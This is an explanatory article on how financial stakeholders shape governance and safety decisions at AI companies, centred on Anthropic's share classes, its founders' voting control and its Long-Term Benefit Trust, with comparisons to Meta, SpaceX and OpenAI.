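# Financial influence over internal governance and safety decisions at AI companies

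## How an AI company is owned and run

Financial influence over safety at AI companies is the effect that investors, founders, suppliers, lenders, customers and shareholding employees have on how a company trains, tests, secures and releases its AI systems. Some vote on who runs the company. Others have no formal say but provide something the company would struggle to replace, such as cash, chips or skilled work. Company law determines who may make decisions, and economics helps explain who makes them in practice.

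The companies that build the most capable models need huge sums of outside money, and some of their leaders also warn that the models could do great harm. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of AI's "very real risks" on the same occasion.

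### Shareholders, directors and officers

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually entitles its holder to a portion of any payouts to shareholders and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and finance chief, and the officers hire and direct everyone else. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs much of what follows.

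Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board, rather than the shareholders, manages the company or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. A shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes cannot order the chief executive to postpone a product, but can usually replace the directors, to whom the chief executive answers. This is because holders of a majority of the voting shares may ordinarily remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. A charter can weaken this power. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need a cause to remove them, and if one class of shares elects particular directors, only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

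Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they act. If directors have met both duties, courts mostly don't review the merits of their decisions. *The Delaware Way*, from the state's own Delaware Corporate Law guide, describes this policy as the business judgment rule. A board may therefore choose an expensive delay. But directors of an ordinary company may consider other people's interests only insofar as doing so serves shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). They can easily justify a delay that spares the company lawsuits or lost customers, but a delay that benefits only people outside the company is harder to defend.

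A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company designed to remove that difficulty. Its charter names a public benefit, and the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people whom the company materially affects. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that directors' latitude to balance these interests extends to deals that transfer control of the company, so PBC directors approving such a deal need not get shareholders the highest price. PBC status allows directors to be cautious more than it requires them to be. As Anthropic, itself a PBC, points out, it leaves directors answerable only to shareholders, who alone elect, remove and sue them.

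Some companies instead have a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay, and its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose. If it controls a for-profit subsidiary, it can choose who runs the business while outside investors take some of the profit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted this arrangement in 2019. According to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed OpenAI, investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI has since restructured, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and owns a large stake in it.

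### Money rights and voting rights

An ordinary share gives its holder two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to part of the company's profits or sale value. Control rights give the holder a say in decisions through votes, vetoes and the power to appoint directors. The two often come in equal proportion, but a company's charter can separate them.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds ten, with ten votes each, and investors hold ninety, with one vote each. The founder then has 10 per cent of the cash-flow rights but 100 of the 190 votes, about 53 per cent, which is enough to elect the whole board. If three more months of safety testing would cost the company $200 million in profit, the founder would bear $20 million and the investors $180 million, yet directors chosen by the founder would make the decision. Likewise, a rushed release that earned an extra $200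 million would bring the founder only $20 million. Separating votes from cash-flow rights therefore weakens the decision-maker's financial motive to avoid delays or rush releases, and leaves more room for whatever else that person cares about, which could as easily be winning as safety.

Anthropic has gone further in separating voting power from economic ownership. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, its seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, holds another that elects a majority of the board; neither share carries economic rights. The founders' economic stake is in ordinary shares, and each founder held about 3.2 per cent of these after the listing, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

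Cash-flow rights also differ in the order in which shareholders are paid. Venture capital firms, which finance young companies, usually buy preferred shares. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that these early investors get paid before others and often on better terms. If they take a first claim of $400 million when the company sells for $500 million, everyone else divides $100 million. If the company sells for $400 million, the staff's ordinary shares are worth nothing, so staff may want to reject an offer that the investors want to accept.

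### The decisions at issue

A safety decision is a choice about training, testing, securing, releasing or pausing an AI system that affects the risk of harm. One such choice is whether to start or pause a training run, in which a large cluster of chips runs for weeks or months to fit a model to its data. A pause is expensive because the bills for chips and buildings generally keep coming. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments due within twelve months at $69.8 billion.

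AI companies publish safety frameworks that state in advance which dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, will oblige them to add safeguards or stop. Setting such a threshold costs a company almost nothing until a model reaches it, and by then someone may want to move it.

Budget decisions about staff and compute (chips and the data-centre time to use them) affect safety because they determine how many tests a team can run before a launch date. A company that delays a release gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Reporting an incident to a regulator, customers or the public can damage a company's reputation and share price, and the people who learn of the incident first are often those the report would embarrass.

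Anthropic gives similar examples in explaining why it created its trust. It wanted its leaders to have reason to evaluate models for catastrophic risk and secure them against hostile states, rather than put being first to market above everything else. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document a company must give prospective shareholders, that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term share value. Hardly any of these choices would go to a shareholder vote, because shareholders vote on directors, mergers and changes to the charter. Anyone who wants to use money to influence a release therefore has to work through the directors, the officers or the resources the officers need.

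### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) supplied the standard terms for the gap between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what happens. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often approve projects from the divisions below them with little scrutiny.

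Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who can represent a board, and an agent, who can represent management. They have several possible projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent may prefer another because it helps his career or demands less effort. If his favourite goes ahead, she can expect only a fraction α of B, and this fraction is called congruence.

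When the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. When only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, since a blind choice might turn out disastrous and his choice at least brings her αB on average. When neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own investigation.

If the board finds out the facts 20 per cent of the time and management 90 per cent, the board makes its own choice in 20 per cent of cases and approves management's in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), although it has the full legal right to decide in every case. How much this matters depends on α. A board loses little by approving its managers' proposals if it wants much the same thing as they do, but it loses a good deal if it cares about caution and they gain from an early launch.

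Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. They remark that directors who wait for the finished papers before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. A board that receives test results on the eve of a launch would be in the same position. The law does little to counter this, because the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. A board cannot solve the problem simply by inspecting everything, because the more likely it is to overrule managers, the less they gain from gathering information and the less they will gather.

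Aghion and Tirole's theory explains real authority by who has information. Managers in their basic model never have a reason to quit, and the paper discusses bargaining power only in a footnote. Money also creates real authority, because the person with the legal right to decide may know what she prefers but be unable to accept the consequences of choosing it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft, the largest investor, which had no seat on the board. Fan and Nguyen recount that investors objected, nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days without anyone outvoting the directors.

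### Who has money at stake

Founders generally want to keep control of the company and carry out their own vision for it. They greatly fear dilution, in which their stake shrinks as new investors buy in, because it could end in their dismissal. Fan and Nguyen cite the software company NetScaler, where one venture capital firm came to own 60 per cent and the founder only 3 per cent.

Financial investors, from venture capital firms to pension funds, want their shares to rise in value and want a chance to sell them. Those who invest before a listing dread a "down round", in which the company has to sell new shares at a lower price than the last ones. The new investors may then demand that earlier investors give up their preferred shares, and may install their own board. A long delay to an important model or a serious accident could cause a down round.

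A strategic investor also supplies the company, buys from it or competes with it. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Microsoft could therefore profit from Anthropic's computing purchases even if its investment did poorly. A strategic investor wants the company's business and access to its technology, and worries that the company will switch to another supplier or outgrow it.

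Employees with shares may have joined for the mission and still have most of their wealth in the company. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing holders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of theirs. Anyone waiting to sell has a reason to dislike bad news before the wait ends. Employees also have both of the sources of real authority described above, because they know things that directors do not and they can resign.

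Lenders want to be repaid with interest. An ordinary lender gains nothing more if the company does spectacularly well but loses if it fails, so it prefers steady revenue, and its loan contract can restrict what the borrower spends or owes to others. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares, so their holders also hope the share price will rise sharply, as shareholders do. Anthropic has issued these notes on a large scale. According to The Tech Portal, a non-cash charge on them accounts for most of the $104 billion net loss that Anthropic recorded over the first nine months of 2026.

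Large customers want a capable, reliable product on acceptable terms, and they fear that the developer will withdraw it or forbid their intended use. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use. By contrast, a hospital or bank might refuse to buy until it had seen more testing.

### Influence, control and corruption

Influence over a decision is the ability to change its likelihood, while control is the ability to settle it. The CMA distinguishes three increasing levels when it examines mergers: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. It looked at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its supply of computing power and its rights to OpenAI's technology, and concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. The CMA acknowledged that there is no clear line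 between the two, and it gave weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder controls a company if it has a majority of the votes, the right to choose most of the board, or at least a third of the votes and enough managerial power to give it equivalent control.

Most financial pressure on safety decisions is legal and falls short of corruption, in which a decision-maker betrays a duty in return for a private benefit. A director who approves a launch because investors argued convincingly for it has been influenced, while one who approves it because a chip supplier secretly paid him is corrupt. A conflict of interest falls between the two and exists when a private stake could distort someone's judgment, even if it doesn't. Under the Delaware Code, owning shares does not by itself give a director of a public benefit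 corporation a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against public benefit.

Financial influence need not push a company towards recklessness. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". A company with more money can better afford to wait, but a chief executive would be expected to say this on such a day, and the promise is not evidence of how the company will act. The record of shareholders who asked for more caution is more informative. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after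 resisting for years the activist shareholders who had tried to raise the matter at its annual meetings. Those shareholders lacked the power to make the product safer. A founders' majority like Anthropic's would hold off such shareholders just as effectively as impatient ones.

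## Shares, votes and board seats

Investors can influence safety decisions by voting on who sits on the board. If each share carries one vote, investors who put in more money get more votes. Suppose a company has 90 million shares worth $100 each and sells 10 million new ones at that price. It raises $1 billion, and the buyer gets 10 per cent of the votes. Each existing holder's percentage falls by a tenth, even though they have sold nothing.

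A founder's stake often shrinks quickly as a company raises money. If a founder starts with 60 per cent and each funding round gives new investors 15 per cent of the enlarged company, the founder has 51 per cent after the first round, 43 per cent after the second and 31 per cent after the fourth. The second round weakens the founder's position most because it ends the founder's majority, which is usually enough to elect the whole board. A founder with a minority of the votes may be unable to elect any directors.

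A minority shareholder can still be powerful if the other shares are widely scattered, because many of their holders never vote. If an investor owns 30 per cent of a company with one class of shares, and the holders of three-fifths of the other shares vote, the investor casts 30 of every 72 votes and needs only about one in seven of the others to choose the board.

Supervoting shares, which carry several votes each, slow the founder's loss of control, but they usually convert to ordinary one-vote shares when sold. The founder in the earlier example holds ten ten-vote shares against the investors' ninety votes. Selling one share would end the founder's majority, leaving the founder with ninety votes and the other holders with ninety-one.

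Non-voting shares avoid that limit. If the same company gave every holder one non-voting share for each share they already owned, the founder could sell all ten of his new shares. His cash-flow rights would fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but he would keep his 53 per cent of the votes. The company could also pay staff or suppliers in non-voting shares without giving them any votes.

Such arrangements have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Among the technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 out of 31 did.

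### Seats, observers and vetoes

Investors in a private company seldom rely on shareholders' meetings to influence it. A venture capital firm that leads a funding round often negotiates the right to name a director. That director owes the company the same fiduciary duties as the other directors, but also knows what the firm hopes to earn and when it hopes to sell its shares.

A director with no personal shares may still work for a large investor, and a list of directors' shareholdings may not show that connection. Yasmin Razavi, a director of Anthropic, is a general partner at Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares. According to Financial Express, she has no shares in her own name and disclaims beneficial ownership of the funds' holdings. Her role at Spark doesn't mean that she puts its interests first.

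A board observer attends meetings and receives the board papers but cannot vote. Observers generally don't owe the fiduciary duties that directors owe, although a contract may require confidentiality, and boards often keep the right to exclude them from discussions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an observer's seat gives an investor information without formal authority. An investor who learns this way that a model has failed a test can press the chief executive immediately, while shareholders without a seat may hear about the test only after the launch, if at all.

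Microsoft obtained an observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman without warning Microsoft. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States were also examining the partnership, so Microsoft stood to benefit from leaving. OpenAI said it would instead brief its main partners and investors regularly.

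Microsoft lost little of its influence over OpenAI by giving up the seat. It kept its investment, continued to supply computing power and still had rights to OpenAI's technology. In 2025, when Microsoft had no representative at OpenAI's board meetings, the CMA found that it had a high level of material influence over the company.

An investor's veto can matter more than a board seat. Holders of preferred shares commonly negotiate the right to block a sale of the company, a change to its charter, heavy borrowing or the issue of new shares that would rank ahead of their own. These rights don't specifically concern safety, but they can affect safety decisions. For example, a developer with $300 million that spends $50 million a month has enough cash for six months. If its safety team wanted to delay a release by four months, an investor with the power to block the next funding round could make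 consent depend on keeping the original date. The board would still have the sole right to choose the date, but if it chose the delay, the company would have two months' money left at release.

The same veto could stop a sale to a careless buyer, so its effect on safety depends on who holds it. Most such rights end when a company goes public, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary shares then. The rights therefore matter mainly at private companies.

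### Anthropic's five classes

Anthropic completed its share sale on 20 November 2026. The sale covered 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). The total was about $93.5 billion, compared with $81.3 billion without the extra shares.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the preliminary prospectus, gives the terms of all five share classes, including Class A. "General votes" in the table are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

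| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share; together 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
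| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

An investor who bought 30 per cent of Class A would hold about 15 per cent of the general votes (0.30 × 49.9 per cent). The founders' holdings listed by Financial Express imply that there are roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares, so the purchase would cost about $185 billion at the offer price. The investor still could not elect any directors. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven, and the founders' share of the vote decides the other three. Even if every other Class A holder sided with the investor, they would lose the vote for those three seats by 49.9 to 50.1 per cent.

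The buyer of 30 per cent of Class A would have about 15 per cent of the votes and about 17 per cent of the economic interest, so its vote would not be especially small for its stake. The 17 per cent estimate includes Class N shares, which earn money but carry no votes, and relies on The Tech Portal's figure of $1.1 trillion for the value of all Anthropic's shares at the offer price. A block of that size could decide a close election in an ordinary company. At Anthropic, no election will be close while the founders agree, and the company warns buyers, in a passage quoted by Lichtenberg, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

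Issuing more shares does not weaken the founders' position. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the Class F share's number of votes adjusts to the number that the other shares carry. With 7.4 billion Class A shares, the Class F share has about 7.43 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 8.43 billion.

The founders also hold Class A shares, which they can vote as they like. Financial Express puts each founder's Class A shares at 1.6 per cent of total voting power, which would bring the seven to about 61 per cent if they all voted the same way.

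Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder in Founder LLC has one vote and that any four can normally direct the Class F share. Dario Amodei therefore cannot control the share alone. Benjamin Mann, who is commonly described as a founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member of the LLC, according to Protos.

If the founders cannot assemble a majority, Founder LLC generally has to cast its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders cast theirs. Libnanews adds that this is subject to a quorum and that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders. If all Class A holders voted, the investor with 30 per cent of Class A would also determine how 30 per cent of the Class F votes were cast, doubling its voting weight from 15 to 30 per cent. A serious disagreement among the founders, perhaps over whether a model was too dangerous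 to sell, could therefore let investors decide a vote on a merger or a director, even though the structure is supposed to limit their influence.

Anthropic's Class N shares carry no votes, so business partners can hold very large stakes without gaining votes. Amazon and Google both hold Class N shares, and their stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, Lichtenberg reports.

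Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, which dilutes the votes of existing ordinary investors. If a partner sold $100 billion of stock at $83 a share, the sale would add about 1.2 billion votes to Class A. The investor with 30 per cent of the class would then hold about 26 per cent of it, and that investor's share of general votes would fall from 15 to 13 per cent. The founders would still have 50.1 per cent of general votes.

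Class E lets employees vote only on particular matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allocating these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. If so, employees who keep their shares would have little say through this class. This arrangement would be an unusual attempt to separate voting power from private gain. Class E ends when Class F does.

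The founders' share was a late addition. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to help insulate its leaders, who had never had extra voting power, from outside shareholder pressure. The company then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has a special share class that raises its founders' votes to just under half of the total, while Anthropic's raises them to just over half. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the drafts, found no founders' share in the first confidential filing, when the trust's power to elect most directors was the main source of control.

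The founders' share has no expiry date, but it starts to lapse if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Libnanews describes a further 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back without payment, and says other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement. If the share ended, Class A holders would decide general votes and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so replacing those directors would take time.

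Anthropic is also exempt from some of Nasdaq's usual rules, because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company". It does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. An executive therefore helps to select candidates for the board that supervises her, although the trust makes the final decision on most seats.

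### One person's majority at Meta and SpaceX

One person holds a majority of the votes at Meta and at SpaceX, while seven people share the majority at Anthropic. Meta develops its own AI models, and SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had about 61 per cent of its votes with about 13 per cent of its shares, because most of his shares carried ten votes each. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had about 42 per cent of its equity and 79 per cent of its votes before the company listed in June 2026. The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with him.

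These figures help explain why activists at Meta made so little progress on children's safety. If every shareholder except Zuckerberg supported a proposal, it would receive 39 per cent of the votes and fail. If the holders of two-thirds of the other votes supported it, it would receive 26 per cent, and someone who saw only that total might reasonably conclude that most investors opposed it.

To make this control last, Meta announced in October 2026 that it would give shareholders non-voting Class C shares as a dividend, which would let Zuckerberg sell shares and keep his votes. A shareholder challenged the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery within a week. The Legal 500 describes a similar dispute at the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after listing. It expects Meta to fare better because Zuckerberg's votes were already in the charter.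 Anthropic put its founders' share in place before any public investor bought in, so those investors could see the terms when they bought.

Meta's founder and Anthropic's founders also differ in how much selling shares would weaken their control. Without Class C, Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority if he sold enough supervoting shares, so he must keep a good deal of money in the company to stay in control. Anthropic's founders as a group have no such constraint. Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

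### Whether founder control protects safety

The case for founder control at an AI company is that some safety decisions are expensive and most shareholders would rather not pay for them. If investors can replace the directors after a bad quarter, a board may hesitate to order a six-month delay. Giving founders a majority of the votes removes that threat. It also helps against a hostile buyer who wants the company's models without its safety precautions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its structure could make an unwanted merger or a campaign to remove directors more difficult.

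It is less clear how much the founders' share adds to this protection. The trust could already elect a majority of the board, so public investors could not have taken over the board even without the share. They could have elected three of the seven directors, backed shareholder proposals and perhaps blocked a merger. Three dissenting directors can demand information and put pressure on a chief executive, but the other four can outvote them. The share mainly moved these lesser powers from public investors to the founders, who also run much of the company.

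That transfer improves safety only if the founders are more cautious than the shareholders they displace. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. These are reasons to expect some restraint, but each founder still held nearly $20 billion of shares at the offer price, after selling about $280 million worth in the listing. The pledge reduces what they can spend on themselves, but a donor may also want a high share price in order to have more to give. UA.News reports that Anthropic warns that the interests of individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

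The founders' votes also don't stop rivals from releasing models first. According to thezvi, Anthropic presents using AI to automate AI development as central to its business in the filing, and says it will lose to competitors if it fails to do so. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, founders whose shareholders can't dismiss them still face pressure to compete, and they need less permission from others to do so. They must also still persuade someone to provide the money if their company needs another $50 billion.

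Ritter's research gives investors some reason to accept founder control. He compared the returns of technology companies listed since 1980 with those of similar stocks over the first three years after listing. Lichtenberg reports that companies with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. But investors are more willing to give up votes to founders whose companies already look exceptional, so founder control may explain little of the difference. High shareholder returns also don't measure safety, since a company could earn them by rushing out a dangerous product that harms people who own no shares.

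Meta's experience with its activist shareholders counts against treating founder control as a safeguard. A voting majority gives a founder's judgment more influence, whether that judgment is good or bad. Dividing the majority among seven people, as Anthropic has, reduces the danger from one reckless person, though the seven have worked together for years and may well share the same blind spots.

Anthropic differs from Meta and SpaceX in who can remove the chief executive. Zuckerberg and Musk can each replace directors who try to dismiss them. Amodei cannot replace the four directors whom the trust elects, and those four could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The trust cannot dismiss him itself, as NDTV Profit notes, and the founders' 50.1 per cent does not count in a board vote. It may matter more in a dispute with the trust, because thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders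 and employees to overrule the trust if they vote together.

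## Boards chosen by people with no financial stake

Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders, but they also own shares worth billions of dollars. Another way to limit financial pressure is to let people who own no shares choose the directors. A mission guardian is a body that can appoint directors or overrule investors to protect a stated purpose, and that has no ordinary investor's stake or duty. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation, although the Foundation fits the definition awkwardly because it has a large shareholding.

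A trustee who owns no shares has no financial reason to oppose or support delaying a model's release, even if the delay would cut the company's value. She may know less about the model than the people who want to release it. She may also like them, or worry that a weakened company would lose to a less careful rival. Whether trustees improve safety depends on who they are, what they find out and who can remove them.

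### One share and four seats

A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for other people's benefit or for a purpose. Anthropic's trust holds the company's only Class T share. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created this class when it closed its Series C funding round, because it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions could affect people far beyond the company. The trust used to hold 1,000 Class T shares. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic merged them into one in September 2026. The trust's power did not change, because it held the whole class before and after.

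The share lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It carries no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, such as mergers. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can give advice, but they don't approve releases. If they dislike a planned release, they have to persuade the directors or replace them.

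Before the listing, holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The directors appointed by the trust were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed Liddell; loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. The trust's fourth seat was vacant.

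The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Suppose Anthropic gave the trustees 30 days' notice that it would transfer a powerful model to another company. They could question their directors and replace any who supported the transfer, and the new board could then cancel it. If the trustees heard only afterwards, new directors could do little, because nobody can reliably recover every copy of a model. The right to notice doesn't let the trustees veto an action, so it helps only if they can act before the notice period ends.

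### Who the trustees are

The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no vote on who the trustees are. But if the trustees choose badly, outsiders can do little about it short of changing or ending the trust.

In October 2026 the chair was Neil Shah, a global health specialist and former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other trustees were the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported in *Anthropic's Listing Is Imminent* that one seat was empty and that the four trustees would fill it themselves. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, in January,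 but TechCrunch did not name him among the trustees in October.

Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise. None of these four trustees became known for work in that field, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. That seems a fair reading of their careers, but the trustees' main task is to choose directors and support them under pressure, and a former central banker may be better at that than a machine-learning researcher. Their lack of technical expertise would matter more if they had to judge for themselves whether a model was dangerous.

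The trust's rules aim to keep trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic, but they don't require trustees to work unpaid. A fixed fee would give a trustee no reason to want a higher share price, but it could make her reluctant to start a dispute that might lead to her losing the post. Since trustees depend on one another for re-election every year, she would have more reason to please her fellow trustees than to please investors. The rules on trustees don't determine what directors chosen by the trustees may own.

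### How secure the majority is

The trust can elect four of the board's seven directors, so it has a majority only if it fills all four seats. Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. For those roughly five months, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. loops reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties under the charter then in force. He could not do so if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal, but the trust's three directors would still have needed a fourth vote to dismiss him.

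The trust also can't always fill all four seats as it likes. According to ifeng.com, one of them belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone to this seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and refer it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. If both the committee and the employees opposed the trust's candidate, the trust could be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors.

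This means employees could decide a dispute over safety. Suppose the trustees wanted a director who would halt a profitable model. Employees hoping to sell their shares soon might vote against the candidate, while those who joined Anthropic for its mission might vote in favour. If the vote used Class E shares, and thezvi is right that those votes depend almost entirely on shares pledged to charity, the employees who had pledged the most would have the most say. He may also have the designated seat partly in mind when he says that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, since a committee that includes a founder can refer the choice to employees.

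### Who could end the trust

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described three ways to amend it. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, which it now has. Shareholders can also amend the trust without the trustees' consent if a supermajority, a specified share of the votes well above half, approves. The designers call this a failsafe for shareholders. They made the required supermajority grow over time so that shareholders would find it harder to undo the arrangement as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

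loops found no such failsafe in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. That charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, along with a supermajority of several share classes. Any power to act without the trustees therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in early October.

A report from before the listing put the threshold for removing the trust at 85 per cent of shareholder votes. The figure is unconfirmed and may be out of date, because the requirement rises over time. The threshold's effect also depends on whose votes count towards it. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of general votes, and the founders own about 1.7 billion of the roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares, or 23 per cent, based on holdings listed by Financial Express. The table shows what an 85 per cent threshold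 would require under three possible rules, assuming every eligible share votes.

| Votes that count | If all the founders want to end the trust | If all the founders oppose ending it |
|---|---|---|
| All general votes, including the founders' special share | They need about 61 per cent of the other Class A shares | Other holders have at most 39 per cent of the votes and fail |
| Class A only | They need about 81 per cent of the other Class A shares | Other holders have at most 77 per cent of the votes and fail |
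| Class A shares that the founders don't own | They have no votes | Other holders need 85 per cent of these shares, worth about $400 billion at the offer price |

Under the rule in the top row, outside investors could not end the trust without the founders' special share. If only Class A shares counted, they would need at least three founders to vote with them. Only the rule in the bottom row would let outside investors end it alone. Amazon and Google would have no votes under any of these rules because they hold Class N shares.

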